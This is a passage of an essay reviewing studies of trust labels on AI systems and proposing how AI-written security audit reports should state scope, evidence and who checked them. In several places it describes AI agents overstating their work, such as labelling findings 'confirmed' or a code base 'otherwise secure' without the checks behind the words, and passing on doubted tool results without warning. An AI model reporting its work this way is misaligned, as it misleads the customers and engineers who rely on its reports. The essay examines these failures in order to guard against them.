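Tausch and colleagues tested how labels affect both trust and behaviour. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to invest through an online bank. (The abstract gives the amount as €10,000, but the main text and the amounts people invested show that this is a mistake.) Any money they didn't invest would go into an account that lost value to inflation and fees.

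Each person read about one of four advisers. Three were versions of FinBot, a robo-adviser (a program that invests customers' money). One version had no label, one had a certificate from the German testing organisation TÜV, and one had a formal proof. The fourth was Holger Müller, a human adviser with a professional certificate.

| | FinBot, unlabelled | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human adviser |
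|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Felt understanding of the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

People trusted the labelled versions of FinBot slightly less than the unlabelled one, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.520). The amounts they invested didn't differ significantly either, whether compared by mean (p = 0.538) or by rank (p = 0.417).

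The experiment doesn't show that verification raised investment, but it doesn't rule out a fairly large effect either. The mean investment was only about €4,300 higher with the verified FinBot than with the unlabelled one, and because the answers varied widely, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −€3,000 to +€12,000. The median was €15,000 higher, but people tended to choose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices near the middle can move the median a long way.

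Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence people's behaviour without their noticing, which would explain why investment seemed to change when trust did not. Further experiments would first have to show that investment does change.

The only significant effect was on how well people felt they understood the adviser. Those who read about the verified FinBot agreed more strongly with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works", although the description of the proof didn't explain how FinBot picks investments. Tausch and colleagues see this as a benefit, because understanding a system helps people use it well. But the scale measures how much people think they know, so the higher score could also mean that they read too much into the label.

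The lack of any effect on trust is more striking because the proof was described as giving formal guarantees of FinBot's "correct functioning", when a proof covers only the properties in its specification. But each label came with a sentence about its limits, such as a warning that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. The money was also imaginary, and the researchers didn't check whether people had noticed or understood the label. The null result could therefore mean that people ignored the labels, or that the warnings led them to discount the labels.

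Investment results affected dependability ratings far more than labels did. At the end, half the participants learned that their adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The average dependability rating was 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though the text partly attributed the outcome to the market. No label had moved that rating by more than 0.02 points. Customers of a security audit rarely get such clear feedback, so a label could influence them more than it did these investors.

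### Experiments in which labels raised trust

One of the same researchers, Magdalena Wischnewski, had already found with another team that seals on AI systems generally didn't change people's trust (*In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024). Participants understood verification seals the least but wanted verification the most, which suggests that "verified" appeals to people who don't know what it involves.

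Three experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found the opposite. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to evaluate applications. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw no label. A more detailed label also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The third experiment used a sample chosen to resemble the UK population and added other systems, including one that recommends music. The table gives the effects on seven-point scales:

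| Experiment | People | Label | Increase in perceived competence | Increase in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | Detailed | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.64 |

All the effects were statistically significant, but their size varied greatly. The simple label had about twice as much effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the scenario was the same. Both recruited people through social media and direct messages. The third experiment found the smallest effects, and it is the best guide because its sample was larger and more representative.

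The third experiment may still exaggerate the effect. All participants read that some AI systems had earned a certificate, and each unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not received one. Ordinary products without a certificate carry no such statement. The text about the label also described a panel of experts who had checked the system, and mentioned no limits. Participants may have given higher ratings partly because they had read that experts considered the system trustworthy.

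People who had just seen a certified system also rated the competence of an uncertified one about 0.3 points lower than people who had not. This lower rating accounted for about a quarter of the gap between the labelled and unlabelled systems. In a security report, readers might likewise take a real fault less seriously if it lacks the label "confirmed", especially if several findings around it have that label.

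In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants, using graded labels that resembled traffic lights. Higher grades increased people's trust, their intention to use the products and the price they considered fair. People rated products without a label about the same as those with a middle grade, even though an unlabelled product may not have been checked at all. A vendor with a poor grade would therefore do better to hide it.

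*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, more so when the stakes were high. De Almeida and colleagues directly tested whether the stakes matter by comparing a label's effect in a high-stakes use, evaluating job applications, and a low-stakes one, recommending music. The effect was about the same in both. People may want a label more when a decision matters without responding to it more strongly.

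The text beside the labels could explain the contradictory results. Tausch and colleagues put a sentence about the label's limits next to each label and found almost no effect on trust, while de Almeida and colleagues put an endorsement there and found a clear effect. But the studies also differed in the product, the country and the questions, and neither varied the sentence about limits on its own.

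### The tipping point

Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020), in *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, offer another explanation for why seals work in some studies and not in others. They tested web seals on 240 people and found that a seal made a website seem significantly more trustworthy only if its perceived trustworthiness was initially below a threshold they call the trust tipping point.

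Bayes' rule predicts something similar without a special threshold. Suppose a label multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5, as in the earlier example of the auditing agent:

| Reader's belief before the label | After the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 10% | 33% | 23 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

A confident reader has little room to become more confident, so an experiment of ordinary size could easily find no significant effect. That null result would look like a tipping point even if the label's effect faded gradually as initial confidence rose. The two accounts differ for readers who are almost sure that a claim is false. If a label can work whenever confidence starts low, these readers should respond well, but by Bayes' rule they should hardly change their minds.

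Wischnewski and colleagues used the tipping point to explain their null result, but it doesn't easily explain why Tausch and de Almeida disagree. Trust in the unlabelled FinBot and the perceived competence of the unlabelled systems in de Almeida's third experiment were both just over halfway up their scales. The scales measure slightly different things, but nothing suggests that one group started far above a threshold and the other far below it.

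People often trust a text less when they know a machine wrote it, so on either account, a label such as "independently verified" may have room to raise their trust in a machine-written report. An accurate label could correct an unfair prejudice against the report, but an inaccurate one could remove the suspicion that might have led a reader to open the log.

### Who stands behind the label

The effect of a label also depends on who issues it. Kahdan and colleagues found that the certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature of a certificate. How often the certifier repeated its checks and which criteria it used had moderate effects, and self-certification had a negligible effect. Wischnewski and colleagues likewise found that a seal was associated with more trust in an AI system among people who trusted the issuing institution, although people who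 trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI.

An AI agent that writes "verified" next to its own finding is certifying its own work. A customer who sees the word in a security questionnaire may not know that the agent chose it, and may assume that an engineer or an outside firm checked the claim. The label would do little harm if readers treated it as they treat a company's self-certification.

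*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a first-year economics course at a UK university in which a lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn course documents into podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions. A teaching assistant whom the students knew from tutorials checked every item against the course materials and corrected mistakes. Students received the materials with the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the assistant's name, so they knew exactly who had checked them. The work took about 30 minutes a week, most of it spent on checking.

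Some students said their trust came from knowing the graduate teaching assistant (GTA). Matteo said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to use the material without ending their scrutiny, and one student said it made him more critical. But others described checking less. Leila had been waiting for a mistake until she learned of the verification, and then "relaxed", while Ravi said he could concentrate on understanding instead of fact-checking. Their reaction was reasonable because someone competent had already checked the material.

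The evidence comes from notes on informal interviews and feedback from 36 students. Nobody measured how often the students checked anything. Students with access to the materials did somewhat better in the exam than the researchers would otherwise have expected. But every student who received the materials also received the label, so the exam results can't show what the label contributed.

Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can keep its influence after the checking behind it has become superficial, for example because AI-written material grows faster than the time available to check it. An engineer who approves five security reports a week might examine each one carefully. At 50 reports a week, the engineer's name would probably reassure colleagues just as much, although each report would get about a tenth of the attention.

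### Whether behaviour follows trust

Most of these studies asked people what they thought or intended to do. Adam, Lins and colleagues looked at whether visitors actually registered on a website. Once the site's initial trustworthiness was above the tipping point, certificates didn't make people more likely to register.

According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, *Certified But Imperfect* compared the attitudes of 644 people before and after they used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people who believed the system was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either attitude, and the system's reliability mattered most. Certification also made people more disappointed when the system performed badly.

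According to the same summary, people followed correct advice from an unreliable system more often when the system was certified. This would be a benefit of the label, because people also lose out when they reject good advice. The summary doesn't include how often they followed wrong advice, which is needed to measure over-trust.

Experience may thus correct the effect of a misleading label if people can see the system's mistakes. Someone who identifies bacteria may learn the right answer after each attempt, but a company that buys one audit a year gets much less practice. Its trust may stay close to the initial level, which the certificate affected.

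Warning labels are another way to test whether changes in trust lead to changes in behaviour. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

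- The basic banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- A stronger one added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The strongest also warned of harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The other two slightly lowered people's opinions of the chatbot. For example, trust in its performance fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. But neither banner reliably made people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

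Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can give a false sense of protection, but the difference between opinion and influence is less clear than their title suggests. With the two stronger banners, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 fall in performance trust. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the effects differ. The researchers decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, and the confidence intervals for this belief reach 0.19 and 0.20, so they don't rule out a fall large enough to matter. The result for making amends is firmer, at least for the strongest banner, where the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

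A warning on a security report might work better than a warning about flattery. The chatbot told people they had behaved well, which most people want to believe, while an engineer usually has no personal stake in whether a reported fault is real. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false news. But those warnings were about particular claims, and a banner such as "AI-generated, may contain errors" that covers a whole report doesn't help the engineer decide which finding to check.

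### An experiment on safety reports

None of these experiments tested a label on an AI-written audit or vulnerability report. The closest are the accounting experiments on limited and reasonable assurance, but those used reports by human auditors. The studies of AI labels mostly surveyed the public about a whole product. In a security report, the label may apply to a single finding, the report's author may have assigned it, and the reader may be an expert who can test the claim.

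Experts probably know that "confirmed" can mean several things, and they can check a finding by running its reproducer, so labels should influence them less than they influence consumers. But experts also read dozens of findings under time pressure, and labels offer a quick way to decide which ones to examine. Labels probably have the most influence on compliance officers and customers, who can't run a reproducer and may see only one sentence of the report.

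An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take a program whose faults they already know and have an AI agent write up 20 findings, ten real and ten false. They would add the word "confirmed" to half the real findings and half the false ones, chosen at random for each reader, and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Readers would decide which findings to accept and earn a bonus for correct decisions. They could open the agent's log or run a test, but each check would use some of their limited time.

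The researchers would measure each premise separately. They could ask readers afterwards which findings had the label and what work the label seemed to stand for. Confidence ratings would measure trust, and a record of every log readers opened and every test they ran would measure behaviour. The main result would be the share of false findings that readers accepted with the label, minus the share they accepted without it. Because the researchers would assign the label at random, it would carry no information about which findings were real, so any increase in acceptance would be over-trust.

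The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the acceptance of false findings, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 385 judgements of labelled false findings and as many of unlabelled ones. Each reader would judge five of each, so the researchers would need at least about 80 readers, and probably more, because some readers will respond to labels much more strongly than others.

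The same design could test whether trust depends on who confirmed the findings. Some readers would read that the agent confirmed them itself, and others that a named engineer or an outside firm did. A separate group would receive a report that lists no findings for a program with known faults. Some copies of that report would include the words "audit complete" and others would not. This group matters most for customers, because they are more likely to receive a clean report than a list of vulnerabilities, and a clean report contains no finding they can test.

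## Wording a report to match its evidence

A customer who receives a clean report has no finding to test, but the report's author can still state which files the agent opened and what it looked for in them. Accountants have a layout for such statements. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contains eight model reports on companies' environmental and social disclosures. The models are staff illustrations, not rules. Such disclosures are very different from a billing service, but readers need much the same information about both.

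### What belongs beside the conclusion

The template reports open with the conclusion. The same section identifies the document, year and pages the conclusion covers. If the auditor examined only some disclosures, the section lists them by title and page. In a later paragraph, the auditor states that they give no conclusion about the rest of the company's annual report.

| What the reader needs | Where the model reports put it | Entry for the billing service |
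|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Opening section | Billing service, version 4.2 |
| Criteria | Opening section, which names the disclosure standards | No customer can open another customer's invoice or change their payment details |
| Procedures | Summary of work, in limited assurance reports | One scan, some reading, requests to a test copy |
| Coverage | Opening section | 140 of 400 source files |
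| What nobody examined | "Other information" | 260 files and the live service |
| Who checked | Basis for the conclusion, and the leader's name if the company is listed | The agent and its version, and any person who repeated a step |
| Who answers for it | Sections on responsibilities, and the signature | The company that ran the agent, and a named person there |
| When it lapses | No entry, only a date | When someone changes the code behind a claim |

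The models don't need an expiry date because they cover a past year. The billing company may release a new version tomorrow, so its report needs one.

In a footnote, the IAASB staff tell auditors not to describe their procedures in an "overstated or embellished" way. Language models need the same instruction, because an agent may write "a comprehensive, multi-layered analysis" when it ran only one scanning tool. The staff also left the summary of work largely blank, partly because they worried that sample text would become boilerplate. An agent can fill in a fixed layout or write "confirmed" without having done the work, so the entries have to come from its log.

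### The billing report, line by line

The agent's original report was "audit complete, two confirmed vulnerabilities, otherwise secure". Suppose its log also records that it read 120 of the 140 files in full, that the fault it never triggered concerns password resets, and that it sent 40 requests to change another customer's payment details.

| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "audit complete" | "The agent opened 140 of the 400 source files in version 4.2 and read 120 of them in full. It did not open the other 260, which Appendix A lists." |
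| "two confirmed vulnerabilities" | "Reproduced on a test copy: while logged in as one customer, the agent requested another customer's invoice and received it. Appendix B contains the script. Suspected from reading the code: a password-reset link may work more than once. The agent did not try this." |
| "otherwise secure" | "A scanning tool searched the 140 files for 30 types of fault and reported none. The agent sent 40 requests that tried to change another customer's payment details, and all 40 failed. The agent gives no conclusion about the other 260 files or the live service." |

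The first replacement separates opening a file from reading it because agents often stop reading partway through. The second lets an engineer see which fault has a script and which is still a guess, and that the test ran on a copy, not the live service.

The third replacement warns readers that the scanning tool missed at least one serious fault, since the invoice leak is in a file the tool searched. They could not have learned this from "otherwise secure". The 40 failed requests are also weaker evidence than they look. Even if they were a random sample of all such requests, they would not rule out a success rate of about 7%, because at that rate a sample of 40 would still contain only failures one time in 20.

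A few more lines would complete the report:

"Agent version 3.1 wrote this report on 3 December. An engineer, named below, ran the script in Appendix B the next day and got the same result. She checked nothing else. The company is responsible for the report. Each result is no longer valid once the code it covers changes."

The compliance officer will not paste all of this into a questionnaire, so the report should also contain a sentence that is safe to copy: "An AI agent opened 140 of 400 files in version 4.2, reproduced one vulnerability and suspects another, and nobody has examined the other 260 files." An officer could still shorten it, but only deliberately.

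The layout should also have a space for the agent's doubts. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents with corrupted results from web searches, other agents and code they had run. Agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning and then passed it on to the user without a warning. When prompted to verify results, they accepted fewer wrong ones and largely kept their accuracy when the results were right.

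### Words to keep for people and accredited bodies

Some words imply that a person or organisation made a decision and will answer for it. An agent can describe its work without using those words.

| Wording | Who should use it | What the agent can write |
|---|---|---|
| "Certified" | An independent body, preferably an accredited one | "The agent compared the code with requirement 4.1" |
| "Attested" | The accountant who signs the conclusion | "The server signed this file" |
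| "In our opinion", "nothing has come to our attention" | A practitioner who follows an assurance standard | The steps it took and their results |
| "Confirmed vulnerability" | The software's maintainers or operator | "The agent reproduced this on version 4.2" |
| "Approved", "risk accepted" | A named person with authority to decide | "Nobody has decided this yet" |

This rule is stricter than ISO/IEC 17000, which lets a company attest to its own product. The stricter rule makes sense when customers can't tell who chose the word.

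An agent can write "passed" or "verified" if the same sentence names the test and the version, or links to the specification that a proof covers. No writer, human or machine, should use "secure" without stating a criterion.

Audit firms also have to watch their wording. Hodge (2026) reports in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* that the Financial Reporting Council has warned them not to overhype their use of AI to sell additional services.

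### Tying each claim to a record

A carefully worded sentence can still be false, so readers need a way to check it against the evidence. Zhao et al. (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that whoever makes a claim must specify four things before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

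In an invented example, a law firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. The rewritten claim covers only emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a written policy. That policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment through a separate authorisation server. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep records.

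The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window for one email. The gateway delivered that email, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it, so this one email contradicts the claim. If the server had lost its log for that hour, the verdict for the email would have been "undecidable". Even complete records could not show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

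The agent's log would not have been enough, even with a valid signature on every line, because signatures protect only the lines that were recorded. If the agent sends an email and doesn't record it, the log looks the same as if it had never sent the email. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on this result and also calls for records to state what they do not establish. In the billing audit, the program that supplies the source files should therefore keep its own list of the files the agent opened.

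Several tools try to connect claims to records automatically. FaithDetector compares an agent's claims with its session records. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside a coding agent, copies its transcript and maps each conclusion to the files, commands and tests behind it. A reader can click on "two vulnerabilities" and follow the links to the request that returned the invoice.

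LEDGER was tried on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data, and LEDGER's map traced the reported daily pattern back through a plot and tables to the source file. In the other, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library. The first version passed its tests, but the agent then noticed a problem with missing locations, fixed it and ran another test. The agent's final message reported one passing run, while the map showed which test covered which behaviour.

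These are demonstrations, and Kim, Miao and Liu did not measure whether the map helped readers catch more errors or how often its links were right. A program copies the transcript, but a language model decides which records support which claim, and Kim, Miao and Liu acknowledge that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The map is a good way to find evidence, but readers still have to open the linked record to check that it supports the claim.

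Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, did measure accuracy. They gave an AI agent 2,335 claims from public fact-checking collections, each with a packet of evidence. The agent had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, was mixed or was missing. It chose the right category 67.6% of the time. It did better at the simpler job of sending doubtful claims back to their author:

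| | Sent back | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,435 claims without full support | 1,270 | 165 |
| 900 supported claims | 295 | 605 |

About 21% of the claims it did not flag were therefore not fully supported. That figure is high partly because most of the claims in the test lacked full support. In a report where only 10% of the claims lack full support, the same error rates would leave about 2% of the unflagged claims without it. Somebody would have to review 38% of all the claims to get this result, and fewer than a quarter of those would lack full support.

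The agent recognised only 44 of the 192 claims with mixed evidence. This is worrying for safety reports, where a claim such as "two confirmed vulnerabilities" can be half right. The agent was also given its evidence, whereas an audit checker may have to find the relevant line among thousands in a log.

A claim that is accurate when an agent makes it can also become false a day later. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) attaches each claim to a digital fingerprint of the code it covers and of everything that code depends on. For example, an invoice page might depend on the login code. If a test of the invoice page passes on Monday and someone changes the login code on Tuesday, the claim's fingerprint changes and the claim lapses. A change to unrelated code leaves the claim in force.

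In tests on five public code collections, this method required rechecking between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims, depending on the collection. A simpler rule that cancels every claim after any change would have required rechecking all of them. Another simpler rule, which looked only at the code named in the claim, missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that should have lapsed.

Assay also blocked all nine of the cheating methods its authors had scripted. No language model took part, so the result doesn't show how well Assay would block methods that an agent invents itself. Tiwari and colleagues warn that a reviewer can still accept a weak set of tests, and that "a mechanical floor invites over-reading".

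### Making readers check before they accept

Links to evidence help only readers who follow them. For other readers, designers can add a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as giving their own answer first or considering why the machine could be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding before seeing the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. An engineer could likewise receive the script for a finding without its label, run the script and record the result before seeing what the agent concluded.

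People tend to dislike such steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and others, in which forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. The most effective steps were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome.

Their own experiment had a less encouraging result. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft from an AI system. They planted an error in three of the plans, and it carried over into the drafts. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

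People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who considered changes (p = 0.008). But no group did significantly better than the people without extra questions. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer questions about assumptions to questions about changes, but no firm evidence that asking either kind is better than asking none.

An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks reverses the original ranking of all four groups, and also the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors. The adjusted odds of an accurate judgement were 0.45 times as high for people who examined assumptions as for those who had no extra questions. One possible explanation is that the analysis counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, examining assumptions more than doubled the odds of an accurate judgement, but only a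 reanalysis of the data could settle this.

The questions did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall. In separate interviews, though, one person said that the question about changes "interrupted my thought process". People rated the combined questions as the most helpful, but these did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so a company that chose a method by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

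The CSIRO experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that showing readers a short piece of the source is an easier method. With three paragraphs from the article, people accepted about a third as many wrong answers as they did with a language model's explanation, but needed about eight seconds longer for a correct judgement. For the 27 findings that the auditing agent labels "confirmed" in a year, the extra time would total about three and a half minutes.

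| Average rating | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The paragraphs were about as easy to use as the explanation and took about as much effort, so better checking doesn't have to make readers unhappy. A security report can do the same by printing the request and the service's response beside the finding. Paragraphs worked less well for answers that summarised the whole article, and a claim about 400 files would have the same problem.

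### Readers who skip the caveats

One objection to careful wording is that the people most likely to over-trust a report are the least likely to read about its limits. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, similarly advise companies not to assume that people will click on a website seal for an explanation, because it may look like just another graphic. Tests of warning labels on chatbots also found small effects at most.

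The CSIRO results may even be too optimistic about readers. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had not opened the supporting material, and replaced participants with two or more such articles. Their figures therefore describe people who looked at the evidence, which a busy compliance officer may never do.

But readers do sometimes use explanatory text. In Low and Boo's experiment, even people who knew little about assurance could tell its two levels apart when both types of report explained the difference. FTC staff recommend making an explanation large, easy to understand and close to the claim it limits. A report can go further by putting the limit in the claim itself, as in "The agent opened 140 of 400 files", so that anyone who reads the claim also reads the limit.

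### Caveats that hide a danger

Careful wording could also lead readers to dismiss a real fault. The CSIRO experiment supports this objection. People who saw the three paragraphs rejected about 16% of the correct answers, while people who saw the model's explanation rejected 2%. The first group may have rejected answers that the paragraphs didn't fully settle.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a third of an agent's findings are real and engineers behave like the people in that experiment. Excerpts from the log would then be better than an explanation only if missing a real fault did less than about six times as much harm as accepting a false one. If the fault is a leak of customers' invoices, missing it could do much more than six times as much harm.

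A report can reduce this risk by stating separately how strong the evidence is and how bad the fault would be. Suppose the suspected password-reset fault has a 20% chance of being real and would cost the company $100,000 if it is. The expected loss is $20,000, and an engineer can test for the fault by using one reset link twice. The report should therefore list the fault near the top, marked "not yet tested".

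The invoice leak needs no hedging, because the agent has the invoice. If a writer adds "may" or "potentially" to every finding, the leak looks no better supported than the password fault. The original report had the same effect when it called both "confirmed". The IAASB models include an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, in which auditors draw attention to something important without changing their conclusion.

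### When a scope statement reassures

A reader who sees 30 types of fault, 40 requests and two appendices may feel that the audit was thorough and forget the 260 files. Auditors seem to recognise this danger. One of the IAASB's model reports, for an auditor who could not reach a conclusion, leaves out the summary of work. A long list of procedures could make readers forget that the auditor gave no assurance.

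Supporting material can also make readers trust a claim they shouldn't. *VArify* (2026) cites research in which even experts on knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) could over-trust a language model's wrong answers when they came with helpful-looking graphics. This is a reason to be cautious about maps such as LEDGER's.

In the CSIRO ratings, people trusted the model's explanation no more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the answers it accompanied much more. This suggests that readers may not notice when an explanation raises their trust in an answer. The paragraphs did not have this effect, so plain records are probably safer than prose about how careful the agent was.

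Nobody appears to have tested scope statements on readers of AI-written audits. Until someone does, a cautious author can say in the first sentence what was not examined and what share of the whole it makes up, then move the list of procedures to the end. If the evidence supports no conclusion, the author should say so plainly and put the list in an appendix.

### US law on misleading labels

Careful wording also reduces legal risk. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has applied it to claims that software can make compliance automatic. The company accessiBe said its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. According to the FTC's complaint of January 2025, the plug-in did not make all its users' sites meet the standard.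 The complaint also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

The FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final settlement in April 2025. accessiBe had to pay $1 million, and without evidence it may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website compliant or keep it compliant over time. The restriction on claims about continued compliance also matters for machine-written audits, because a result for version 4.2 of a system is not evidence about version 4.3.

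A label can mislead people about when a check took place as well as what it covered. ControlScan sold websites security and privacy seals that displayed the current date. The FTC alleged in 2010 that the company had issued some seals with "little or no verification", reviewed some sites only weekly and never rechecked others. The FTC's order (2010) bars the company from misrepresenting the verification "conducted by any party" or how often it is done. An AI agent that puts today's date on last month's scan would also mislead readers about when the check took place.

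TRUSTe, whose privacy seals Edelman had studied, settled with the FTC in 2014 without admitting wrongdoing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), the FTC said the company had failed to carry out promised annual reviews of sites with its seal. Edelman had published his findings years earlier, so enforcement can be slow even when evidence is public.

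The FTC's most detailed guidance on seals concerns environmental advertising. Under *Certifications and seals of approval*, the section of the US federal code (eCFR) containing this guidance, a company that awards a seal to its own product must say so clearly. A company certified by someone else still needs evidence for what the seal implies. FTC staff also hold the certifier responsible. In 2015 they sent warning letters to five certifiers and 32 companies that displayed the certifiers' seals.

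One example in the guidance is a window cleaner with an "Environment Approved" seal. Although an independent expert body examined 35 of the product's environmental attributes, the seal is likely to be deceptive because buyers will take it to mean that the product has far-reaching benefits. The company can correct this by stating clearly that the seal covers only specific, limited benefits. By analogy, passing 35 tests would not justify calling the billing service "secure". But the guidance does not cover software audits, so the FTC would have to make that argument under the general ban on deception.

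No FTC case about an AI-written security audit appears to have become public by early December 2026. The reported class action over Delve is a private lawsuit. The closest regulatory case is a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026, reported in Saram Consulting's *How Auditors Are Tackling AI in Life Sciences* (2026). The company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records, but it had never validated its manufacturing process. Saram Consulting, which sells AI compliance software, also reports that Britain's medicines regulator received AI-generated inspection responses citing regulations that do not exist.
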